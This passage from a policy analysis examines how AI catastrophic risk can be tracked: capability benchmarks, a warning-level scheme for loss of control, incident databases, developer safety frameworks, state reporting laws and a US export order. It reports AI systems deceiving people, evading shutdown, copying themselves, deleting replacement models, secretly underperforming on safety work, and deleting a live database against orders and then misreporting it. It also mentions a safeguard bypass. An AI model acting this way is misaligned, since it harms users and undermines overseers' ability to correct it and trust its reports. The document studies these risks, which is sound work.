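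In July 2026, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) gave a slower rate, with task length doubling every four to seven months. The UN says the panel's 40 members serve independently of governments and companies, but the panel took this figure from a single study. Over a year, task length grows 3.3-fold if it doubles every seven months, eightfold if every four, and tenfold at METR's latest rate.

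The panel was writing only about "certain software tasks", but a Reuters story in The Express Tribune, *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026), described a doubling of AI's "task complexity", which sounds as if it covers every kind of work. In January, METR (2026) reported that horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software, but that horizons for tasks that require seeing and using a computer screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. If that ratio still held, a system with a 40-hour horizon for software would have one of only 24 minutes to an hour for these screen tasks.

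The horizon also depends on how reliable the system has to be. If *t* is the time a task takes a person, *h* is the time horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, the chance of success is

*p* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ).

With *h* at 40 hours and *b* at 1, the system succeeds half the time on 40-hour tasks and 80% of the time on 10-hour tasks. It reaches 99% only on tasks of about 24 minutes or less. The success rate that matters depends on the danger. Someone who uses AI to look for a flaw in a website can accept nine failures in ten attempts, because trying again takes little effort. An AI system trying to escape its developers' control might get only one chance.

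### How far to trust the time horizon

By May 2026, METR's tasks were too easy to measure the abilities of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview precisely. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and The Decoder reported that METR would not give precise estimates in that range. The November update added tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer, so the latest reading depends partly on those estimates.

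The estimated growth rate is more reliable than the estimated horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out of its averages, raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger professionals had attempted the harder tasks, which could bias the growth rate too.

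Equal percentage increases in task length do not represent equal gains in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) examined results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. Progress in ability could therefore speed up or slow down while the doubling time stayed the same.

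A more serious doubt is whether the results carry over to real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons estimated from test scores with data that OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of AI. For the same models at 80% success, the test-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam's ratios for the best models of September imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

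Naam also responds to the objection that some real tasks are impossible, which could explain part of the gap. If 15% of requests were impossible for anyone, an AI system would have to succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. But OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the test-based trend predicted, and a constant share of impossible tasks would not obviously explain that.

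METR's own update found a similar weakness. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train AI more easily on work that a computer can check, such as code and mathematics. The time horizon is therefore better evidence about cyberattacks, where an attacker soon learns whether an attempt worked, than about a plot that would take months of good judgement.

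### The Epoch Capabilities Index

An individual test stops being informative once the best models score almost full marks. On GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, the UN panel reports that the top score rose from 36% in 2023 to about 95%. On FrontierMath, a mathematics test, the top score rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026.

The research group Epoch AI gets around this by combining many tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch estimates each test's difficulty and each model's ability together, so it can compare models that took different tests. In November 2026, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest scores. The Automated AI Risk Outlook, the running forecast by AI models, uses the index to choose its forecasters.

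The index is better at ranking models than at measuring how far apart they are. A rise of five points might mean that AI can do a new kind of work, or only that it makes fewer mistakes on work it could already do. A top score also does not mean that a model can replace a skilled employee. Kelly Hong (2026) of Epoch AI, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from the group's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard that Epoch expects of its staff.

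An AI model's general ability is also a poor guide to the particular dangers it poses. For biological risk, the most direct measurement is still the 2025 laboratory trial with novices, which nobody repeats on a fixed schedule.

### Signs that AI is escaping control

A capable model may never try to do harm, so researchers also watch how models behave. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) propose a scheme for this in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. They borrow Indications and Warning, a method US intelligence agencies developed during the Cold War to anticipate missile launches, troop deployments and arms build-ups.

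Analysts using this method first list the steps an enemy would probably take before attacking, which they call indicators. They then look for evidence that the enemy is taking those steps, which they call indications. For example, "fuel trucks move towards the border" is an indicator, and a satellite photograph of the trucks is an indication. For AI, the indicators are behaviours that could lead to a loss of control, and the indications are documented cases of those behaviours in laboratories or products.

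| Indicator | What the AI system does | Possible sign |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Secretly pursues its own goals while appearing to obey | Missing or invented explanations of its reasoning |
| Manipulation | Exploits vulnerable users or weak oversight, or works with other AI systems to evade control | It adapts its approach to how easily each person is influenced |
| Deception | Makes people believe false things | Its answers differ between tests and real use |
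| Self-preservation | Avoids shutdown, correction or replacement | It returns to old behaviour after a safety update |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Seeks access, money, data or human help beyond its limits | Unexpected network connections or requests for permissions |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Competently pursues the wrong goal | It does well in training but causes harm in new situations |
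| Model and behaviour drift | Gradually becomes less truthful or less safe | Changes to the model that nobody logged |

Goal misgeneralisation can occur without hostile intent. For example, a chatbot trained to earn high satisfaction ratings might learn to agree with everything its users say, including dangerous mistakes. Goal drift would be most worrying in an AI system that improved itself by changing its own design or training.

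The list comes from expert judgement. The think tank held four private discussions with AI companies, safety researchers and academics between April and October 2025, interviewed specialists and ran two crisis exercises. Nobody can check the indicators against past cases, because no loss of control has happened on the scale that worries the experts.

### The evidence behind the scheme

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues conclude that all seven behaviours have already appeared, and list eleven things AI systems can do. AI systems can invent data to hide their actions, target vulnerable users, learn deception when training rewards it, and hide their reasoning from researchers' inspection tools. They can also get around shutdown mechanisms, rewrite their own instructions to protect their goals, copy themselves to outside servers, and delete the models meant to replace them. Two of the eleven findings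 are about systems that behave differently when they detect a test.

The other three are that systems become less aligned over time, pursue unintended goals in unfamiliar settings, and write code that works but isn't secure. Insecure code is weak evidence of a coming loss of control, because a system can write it without having any aim of its own.

In the most detailed case, from 2025, an AI coding assistant deleted a company's live database although its users had repeatedly told it to change nothing. It then created more than 4,000 fake user records and falsely told the users that they could not restore the data. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues interpret this as deception, self-preservation and scheming. The deletion and the fake records are facts, but the motive is an inference. For example, the assistant might have been mistaken about restoring the data, not trying to prevent a correction.

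An older case offers clearer evidence of deception, though it happened in a test and served a trivial purpose. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, testers gave it a puzzle that websites use to keep out robots. GPT-4 hired a person online to solve the puzzle, reasoned in writing that it should not reveal that it was a robot, and claimed to have poor eyesight.

The UN panel reports similar behaviour in laboratories, where AI systems have violated safety instructions to avoid shutdown. It also finds that leading systems are getting better at recognising when they are being tested.

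### Six levels of warning

The scheme turns such cases into a warning level between 0 and 5.

| Level | What people have observed |
|---|---|
| 0 | None of the seven behaviours |
| 1 | Cases only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated cases in real use, or several studies that find the same behaviour |
| 3 | Several cases in real use that follow a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread cases, three or more behaviours in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm |
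| 5 | Controls have failed, corrections don't work, and people have few ways to contain large-scale harm |

The database case alone is enough for Level 2. It could support a higher level, since Tkeshelashvili and colleagues find three of the behaviours in it, along with concealment and real damage. The only Level 4 condition it clearly fails is that cases be widespread. Analysts could therefore assign different levels to the same evidence, depending on whether they require every condition or only some.

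Heavy use of AI could also raise the level even if the systems didn't change. According to the UN panel, more than a billion people use conversational AI every week. If each had ten conversations a week and one conversation in 100 million involved serious deception, there would be 100 cases a week. That would look like a consistent pattern in real use, even though the behaviour would be extremely rare. A rate, such as cases per million hours of use, would be more informative, but only the companies have the data to calculate it.

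Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that there is no hard evidence yet that AI could cause a loss of control. They argue that even a 5% chance of the worst case should make loss of control a national security priority. On their evidence, the behaviours that would precede a loss of control do occur, but nobody knows how often they lead to one.

### AI's access to machines, weapons and laboratories

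RAND researchers looking for an extinction scenario concluded that, to cause human extinction, an AI system would need to control key physical systems and be able to keep working without human maintainers. No regularly published measure tracks either capability.

Counting the power stations and factories that AI controls would require a definition of control and owners willing to report. Software that opens a valve by itself clearly has control, but it is less clear how to count software that recommends opening the valve to an operator who accepts 99% of its recommendations. A survey that counted only automatic commands would miss much of the dependence on AI.

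Secrecy is the main obstacle to tracking the use of AI in weapons. Several armed forces use AI to support battlefield decisions, but outsiders learn of this mostly from announcements and leaks. For nuclear weapons, the closest thing to a public indicator is the promise by China and the United States to keep people in charge of launch decisions, but outsiders can't tell from it how much the officers who advise a president rely on AI.

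AI already operates some laboratory equipment. The UN panel reports that AI agents in "self-driving" chemistry laboratories have sped up materials discovery more than tenfold. Nobody regularly publishes how many such laboratories exist, or how many of them check what remote customers are making. Those two figures would be more useful for tracking biological risk than another written test.

Physical skill is the part of self-maintenance that researchers can measure most easily. In a January note, METR estimated Claude 4.5 Sonnet's time horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes, when leading models could already complete software tasks that take people hours. This is a single old measurement of an everyday task, but it suggests that AI was then far from being able to repair its own power stations.

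### Incident databases and cybercrime losses

The UN panel mentions two independent databases of AI incidents, one kept by MIT and the other by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. A third, the AI Incident Database, lists the deletion of the company database as incident 1152, which suggests that it held roughly that many entries by 2025.

These totals depend on reporting as well as on harm:

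reported incidents = actual incidents × share that someone reports.

If actual incidents fell from 1,000 to 800 while the share reported rose from 10% to 20%, the count of reported incidents would rise from 100 to 160. A new law or a burst of press attention could raise the share reported. The count would fall if journalists lost interest in a common type of harm.

Coverage is also uneven. The UN panel finds that evidence on AI's effects comes mostly from rich, English-speaking settings, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that failures in poorer or war-torn countries may go unnoticed for a long time. No database includes successful deception, because nobody knows it happened.

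Statisticians can partly correct for incidents missing from the databases with a method ecologists use to count animals. Suppose one database lists 300 incidents, another lists 200, and 60 appear in both. The second database then includes 20% of the incidents in the first. If the two were compiled independently, the second should also include about 20% of all incidents, which puts the total at about 1,000. In practice, both databases probably rely on much of the same news coverage, so they overlap more than independent ones would and the estimate is too low.

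Company reporting may improve the data. The UN panel notes that providers of high-risk AI systems in the European Union will have to report serious incidents. The number of reported incidents will probably jump in the first years of such a rule, but that would not by itself mean that AI had become more dangerous.

Cybercrime losses are a more established measure. Americans reported almost $21 billion in losses to the FBI in 2025. The total is published every year in dollars and is easy to compare with forecasts, but it has three weaknesses as a warning of catastrophe. It includes much crime that doesn't involve AI. It depends on victims coming forward, and some may be too ashamed to report a fraud. Theft is also a different kind of harm from the loss of water or power. An intruder who got into the controls of a hundred power stations and waited would add nothing to the total, even though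 a single $5 billion theft would raise it by almost a quarter without endangering anyone's food supply.

### Food, power and pandemic preparedness

Whether a shock becomes a global catastrophe depends partly on how well people can cope with it, and the best data on this are about food. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization publishes regular estimates of world cereal stocks, and Denkenberger and colleagues put the world's stored food at about half a year's supply. Who would eat also depends on how quickly countries could switch to other foods and whether those with plenty of grain would ban exports. No one regularly measures how much food the world's factories could produce without sunlight.

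Electricity companies in many countries report how many hours of power the average customer loses in a year. This figure mostly reflects storms and equipment faults. A grid whose customers lose only an hour a year might still take months to recover from an attack that destroyed its largest transformers, and no regular worldwide measure covers recovery from a failure on that scale. Governments could count how many water systems and hospitals have tested running without the grid, and for how many days.

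Countries score their own pandemic preparedness every year for the World Health Organization. Governments have a reason to score themselves generously, but outside scores can mislead too. In 2019, the Global Health Security Index, an independent assessment, ranked the United States first in the world and the United Kingdom second. Both then suffered heavy losses from COVID-19. The index measured laboratories, plans and hospitals better than it measured whether leaders would use them well. Results from timed exercises would be harder to inflate. One could measure how many days a country needs to identify an unfamiliar virus and distribute a test for it.

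Kasirzadeh's idea of watching whether societies take longer to recover from shocks of the same size would cover all three areas. Nobody yet publishes a data series on recovery times, and large shocks are so rare and varied that detecting a trend might take decades.

### The blind spot inside AI companies

METR's time-horizon chart covers only public models, and METR warns readers not to treat it as a complete record of the most capable models. Customer incident reports also can't cover models that customers have never used.

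On November 24, 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believe the companies can release their strongest models safely. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want training to stop. Staff are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back.

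This is testimony, and outsiders can't tell how many employees share the fear or what happened in the tests. But the public indicators do miss models that companies haven't released. If task length doubles every 3.6 months and a company keeps a model to itself for six months, the best model can handle tasks about three times as long as the public chart shows. If companies stopped releasing their strongest models, the chart would level off while ability kept rising, and governments might relax as the danger grew.

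Outside inspection closes only part of the gap. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR access to internal evidence on how much AI speeds up the company's research. Newsroom America describes the conclusion as a possible doubling of the pace of research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that the redactions mattered, but readers can't check how it reached its conclusions. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

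Naam calls the redactions irresponsible and notes that OpenAI and Google have published more about their internal use of AI. Anthropic's reason deserves some weight, since people who worry about AI don't want to speed up the company's rivals. But it justifies hiding methods more than hiding results, such as how often internal models break their rules.

Governments are not much better informed. The UN panel finds that government experts mostly receive whatever test data developers choose to share. For example, OpenAI decided to publish the finding that one of its models had secretly done worse work on safety research, which is how outsiders learned of it.

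### Which catastrophes each indicator warns of

An AI system would need to maintain its own machines to cause extinction but not to cause a smaller catastrophe, so progress towards that ability is mainly a warning of extinction. The behaviours in the think tank's scheme could lead to either outcome. Nobody regularly measures the only indicator in the table that is specific to extinction.

| Indicator | Who measures it | Latest reading | Warns of |
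|---|---|---|---|
| Length of tasks AI can complete | METR | About a working week, doubling every 3.6 months | Both |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Epoch AI | Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead | Both |
| Novices' success at making a virus with AI | Occasional laboratory trials | 5.2%, compared with 6.6% without AI (2025) | Survivable catastrophe |
| Scheming, deception and resistance to shutdown | Institute for Security and Technology | All seven behaviours observed | Both |
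| Power stations and factories under AI control | Nobody regularly | None | Both |
| AI's role in nuclear decisions | Nobody regularly | A promise by China and the United States | Survivable catastrophe |
| AI's ability to maintain its own machines | Nobody regularly | About two minutes of coffee-making (one older model) | Extinction |
| Reported AI incidents | OECD, MIT and the AI Incident Database | More than 1,100 entries in the last of these by 2025 | Survivable catastrophe |
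| Cybercrime losses | FBI | Almost $21 billion in 2025 | Survivable catastrophe |
| World food stocks | Food and Agriculture Organization | About half a year's supply, according to Denkenberger and colleagues | Survivable catastrophe |

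## What should happen when a warning sign appears?

A warning protects people only if someone acts on it in time. In October 1974, a United Airlines crew misunderstood an instruction while approaching Dulles airport near Washington and narrowly missed a mountain ridge. United told its own pilots about the problem, but the warning didn't reach TWA's pilots. Six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and flew into the ridge, killing all 92 people on board.

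A complete plan needs a measurement, a threshold, a named decision-maker, an action and a deadline. A government that worried about AI helping novices to make viruses could adopt a plan like this one:

1. A health agency repeats Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial every six months.
2. The threshold is 25% of novices succeeding with AI when only 5% succeed without it, the result that forecasters said would make them much more worried about an outbreak.
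3. A named official confirms the result.
4. The official orders DNA suppliers to screen all customers and orders, and AI companies to limit advanced help with biology to vetted users.
5. Both orders take effect within 14 days.

Each agency can wait for another to act if no official is named, and companies can negotiate for months if there is no deadline. Even this plan is slow, because AI could reach the threshold just after one trial and nobody would know until the next. Running trials every three months would save far more time than cutting the deadline to a week.

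### How Anthropic ties safeguards to thresholds

Large AI developers publish safety frameworks that list which safeguards are needed for which AI abilities. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) worked much like a tripwire, with a public commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptably low. The company dropped this commitment in February 2026. Semafor, a news site, reports that an executive saw no sense in making unilateral commitments if competitors were "blazing ahead".

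Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version effective July 8, 2026) separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for every developer |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep filters and access controls at least as strong as today's | Make a strong case that individuals and small teams won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
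| AI replaces the rare experts needed to develop new ones | Extend these protections to more uses, and advise governments on early detection | Make the same case for well-funded attackers |
| AI with access to sensitive systems could sabotage them | Report on its models' abilities and behaviour, and how it monitors them | Make a strong case that AI won't commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely |
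| AI automates AI research | Log all critical development work, test new security methods and get an outside review | Make a strong case that state-backed users, company insiders and the AI itself won't cause a catastrophe |

Anthropic does not promise to follow the right-hand column whatever other companies do. It argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace of development. It does promise that if it reaches the last threshold with a clear lead over its competitors, it will delay development until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk. The argument against pausing alone is reasonable for one company, but if every company acted on it, no threshold would stop any of them.

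The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is good enough and whether to go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of the directors. The board and the trust must approve the assessment only if it relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models already pose similar risks. The board can also change the policy after consulting the trust, and no outsider can veto any of these decisions.

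Vague thresholds give decision-makers more discretion. In February, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but wrote that ruling this out was getting harder and involved more subjective judgement than it would like. Under the current policy, the threshold is crossed if AI can replace all the company's researchers and research engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is the probable cause. Doubling researchers' productivity does not count as doubling progress, so METR's October finding that AI may have doubled the pace of Anthropic's research doesn't settle whether the company has crossed the threshold. A framework could avoid such disputes by treating a threshold as crossed whenever the developer can't rule it out.

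### What three state laws require

California, New York and Illinois have turned parts of these voluntary frameworks into legal duties. Their laws cover developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and add further duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. The reporting rules in the table come from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025); the New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026), a section of the state's RAISE Act; and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

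| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Time to report a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe it happened | Same as New York |
| Time to report if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | Not required | Not required | From January 2028 |

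Suppose a developer discovers that a model is evading its monitoring, 20 days before this leads to serious harm. If officials need four days to investigate and five to act, they need the report by day 11. New York's deadline would fall on day 3, leaving eight days to spare, but California's would fall on day 15, four days too late. The 24-hour rule would help only if the developer realised that someone was in imminent danger.

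*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the three definitions of "catastrophic risk" as virtually identical. Each covers the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading control.

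This threshold is far below the death of a tenth of humanity, so a report about 50 casualties could give warning years before a much larger disaster. But the definitions leave out harms that build up over many incidents, such as the gradual loss of human control over institutions. They also exclude lawful activity by the federal government, so they would not cover a government that used AI to entrench itself legally.

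The duty to report applies to "critical safety incidents", and the New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026) lists four kinds:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk leads to actual harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
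- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

California and Illinois use the same list. The first three kinds require that harm has already happened. If a developer's most dangerous model were stolen, the developer would not have to report the theft under this rule until someone got hurt, even if the thieves used the model for years. The fourth could give earlier warning, but the developer has to judge whether the risk has risen materially. OpenAI's discovery that a model had secretly done worse work on safety research shows how hard that judgement can be. A lawyer could argue that poor work, even if concealed, is not an attempt to defeat the company's controls.

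The laws also set few rules for what officials should do with a report. New York's new oversight office must review each one and may pass it to other agencies. From 2028 it will send the governor and legislative leaders an anonymised yearly summary, but the reports will stay confidential. The original RAISE Act, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces, would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The state replaced that text in March 2026, before it took effect.

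New York can fine a developer $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A first fine would be about a millionth of Anthropic's $965 billion valuation. A developer also violates the law if it fails to follow its own safety framework, which gives its voluntary thresholds some legal force. But it can still rewrite those thresholds if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. The law firm warns that the federal government might try to overturn the state laws.

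The Illinois audits address part of the secrecy problem. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, and must get access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer must publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. The audit checks whether the company follows its framework and publishes what the law requires, not whether its models are safe. At METR's latest rate, the length of tasks AI can complete would grow tenfold between audits.

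*Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports how 24 US experts assessed 11 types of legal and policy measure in early 2025. The experts thought voluntary safety standards and rewards for finding and disclosing risks were the most promising, and mandatory audits among the least. Illinois has since shown that a state can pass an audit requirement, but no audit has yet tested whether the requirement works.

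### The US order of June 12, 2026

The US government has already acted on a warning about an AI model, without having published a threshold or procedure for doing so. On June 12, it ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the company had released. Kahn reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026) that the order arrived at 5:21 pm and also covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company disabled both models for everyone that night.

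Officials had learned of a way to bypass the safeguards that kept Fable 5's users from accessing the hacking abilities of Mythos, its underlying model. Anthropic replied that the method worked in only one specific case and could bring out similar abilities in other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Restricting foreigners was also an odd remedy for weak safeguards, since an American criminal could use the same method.

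The government did not publish the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) suggests that the government probably relied on a 2018 law that lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs an export licence. The department didn't publicly explain the danger or what Anthropic had to do to end the suspension. The secrecy led some people to suspect that officials were punishing Anthropic, which had fought the Pentagon over the military use of its models. Others thought Anthropic had invited the order by describing Mythos as too dangerous for general release.

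The government lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*. The safeguards also inconvenienced customers, because Fable 5 now passed some routine coding tasks to an older model, according to RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm. So the order came quickly and led to extra protection, but only at one company, and if Anthropic was right about GPT-5.5, an attacker could have switched to that model.

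The Forecasting Research Institute had closed its survey on government restrictions two days before the order. The median expert and the median superforecaster gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The experts put the chance at 25% by 2028 and 75% by 2034. The June order didn't count as such a restriction because both models were already public.

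Forecasters who expected an early restriction saw Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos as evidence that AI models now had dangerous abilities, and pointed to EU powers due to take effect in August 2026. Those who expected a later one thought voluntary restraint would replace government action, and that governments usually regulate how people use a technology after its release. Waiting is riskier with models that anyone can download, because nobody can recall every copy, whereas a company can switch off a model that runs only on its own computers.

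### Would a smaller disaster prompt protection?

Some of the panel's forecasters expected smaller AI disasters to bring protective rules before one killed a tenth of humanity. There is some support for this in how countries responded to past disasters. After the TWA crash, the United States set up a confidential system, run by NASA, for pilots to report near misses. After an outbreak of the respiratory disease MERS killed 38 people in South Korea in 2015, the country changed its laws so that laboratories could use new tests quickly in an emergency. That helped it test widely for COVID-19 in early 2020.

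Near misses have often been less persuasive than deaths or serious damage. In 1977, a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The operators mistakenly cut back the emergency cooling water but recovered in time. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer urged the company to warn other plants. The warning never reached the operators at Three Mile Island, who made the same mistake in 1979, and about half of the reactor's core melted. The industry then founded an institute to inspect plants and share lessons. The three state AI laws repeat part of the failure to act on near misses, because they require reports mainly after someone has suffered harm.

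Even a fatal disaster may not prompt an adequate response if people dispute its cause. When a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, Boeing's defenders blamed the airline and its pilots as well as the aircraft's software. The US regulator estimated that, without a fix, the software fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. It warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. Regulators grounded the aircraft worldwide only after a second crash killed 157 people in March 2019. An AI disaster could be harder to explain than a plane crash, because investigators might have to decide whether a model made a mistake, deceived its users or followed a criminal's instructions.

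Attention can also fade, and governments can respond badly. Funding for vaccines against SARS, a close relative of COVID-19, dried up after the 2003 outbreak ended. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany shut reactors early and burned more coal than it otherwise would have, even though coal pollution kills far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power. A government frightened by an AI attack might similarly rush to build more powerful military AI.

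Some disasters may happen without a smaller one first. A deceptive AI system might behave well until it could succeed, and an engineered virus might spread worldwide on its first release. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Mariami Tkeshelashvili argues that the most dangerous scenario is a loss of control so gradual that nobody notices until it is too late. She says people often dismiss the early signs in commercial products as "glitches".

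The panel's experts think a smaller AI disaster is much more likely by 2050 than one that kills a tenth of humanity, but the smaller one wouldn't necessarily come first. If a smaller disaster came before 70% of the larger ones, people identified its cause in 60% of those cases, and half of their responses worked, waiting for a smaller disaster before acting would prevent only 21% of the larger ones. These three percentages are invented, but even fairly hopeful ones would give a low result.

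### The cost of acting on a false alarm

A government that acts early will often act on false alarms. In 1976, after a new strain of swine flu killed an American soldier, the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a pandemic that never came. The vaccine caused roughly one case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disorder that can cause paralysis, for every 100,000 people vaccinated. The government stopped the programme within months, and the episode damaged trust in later vaccination campaigns. Some experts had proposed stockpiling the vaccine and using it only if the virus spread, which would have kept most of the protection at much lower risk.

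Lost trust can do more harm than the response itself. Suppose everyone complies at first, and each public false alarm leads 5% of those still complying to stop. About 60% would comply after ten false alarms and 6% after 55, which is roughly the number of false alarms per real catastrophe in the earlier example of a rare-event indicator. The June order may have had a similar effect on companies. Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, warned that it would make investors doubt American AI companies and encourage Chinese-born researchers to leave.

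Governments can limit these costs by starting with steps that few people notice and are easy to undo, such as repeating a test or sending inspectors. They can save suspensions for stronger evidence, and publish the reason for each one and the conditions for ending it. They could match these responses to the think tank's warning levels for loss of control. But Ritika Verma, who helped design the levels, says in the Institute for Security and Technology interview that people can still correct course at Level 3 and may start to lose that ability at Level 4. Governments would therefore have to be ready to suspend a model at Level 3, before widespread harm had proved the danger, and accept that some suspensions would prove unnecessary.
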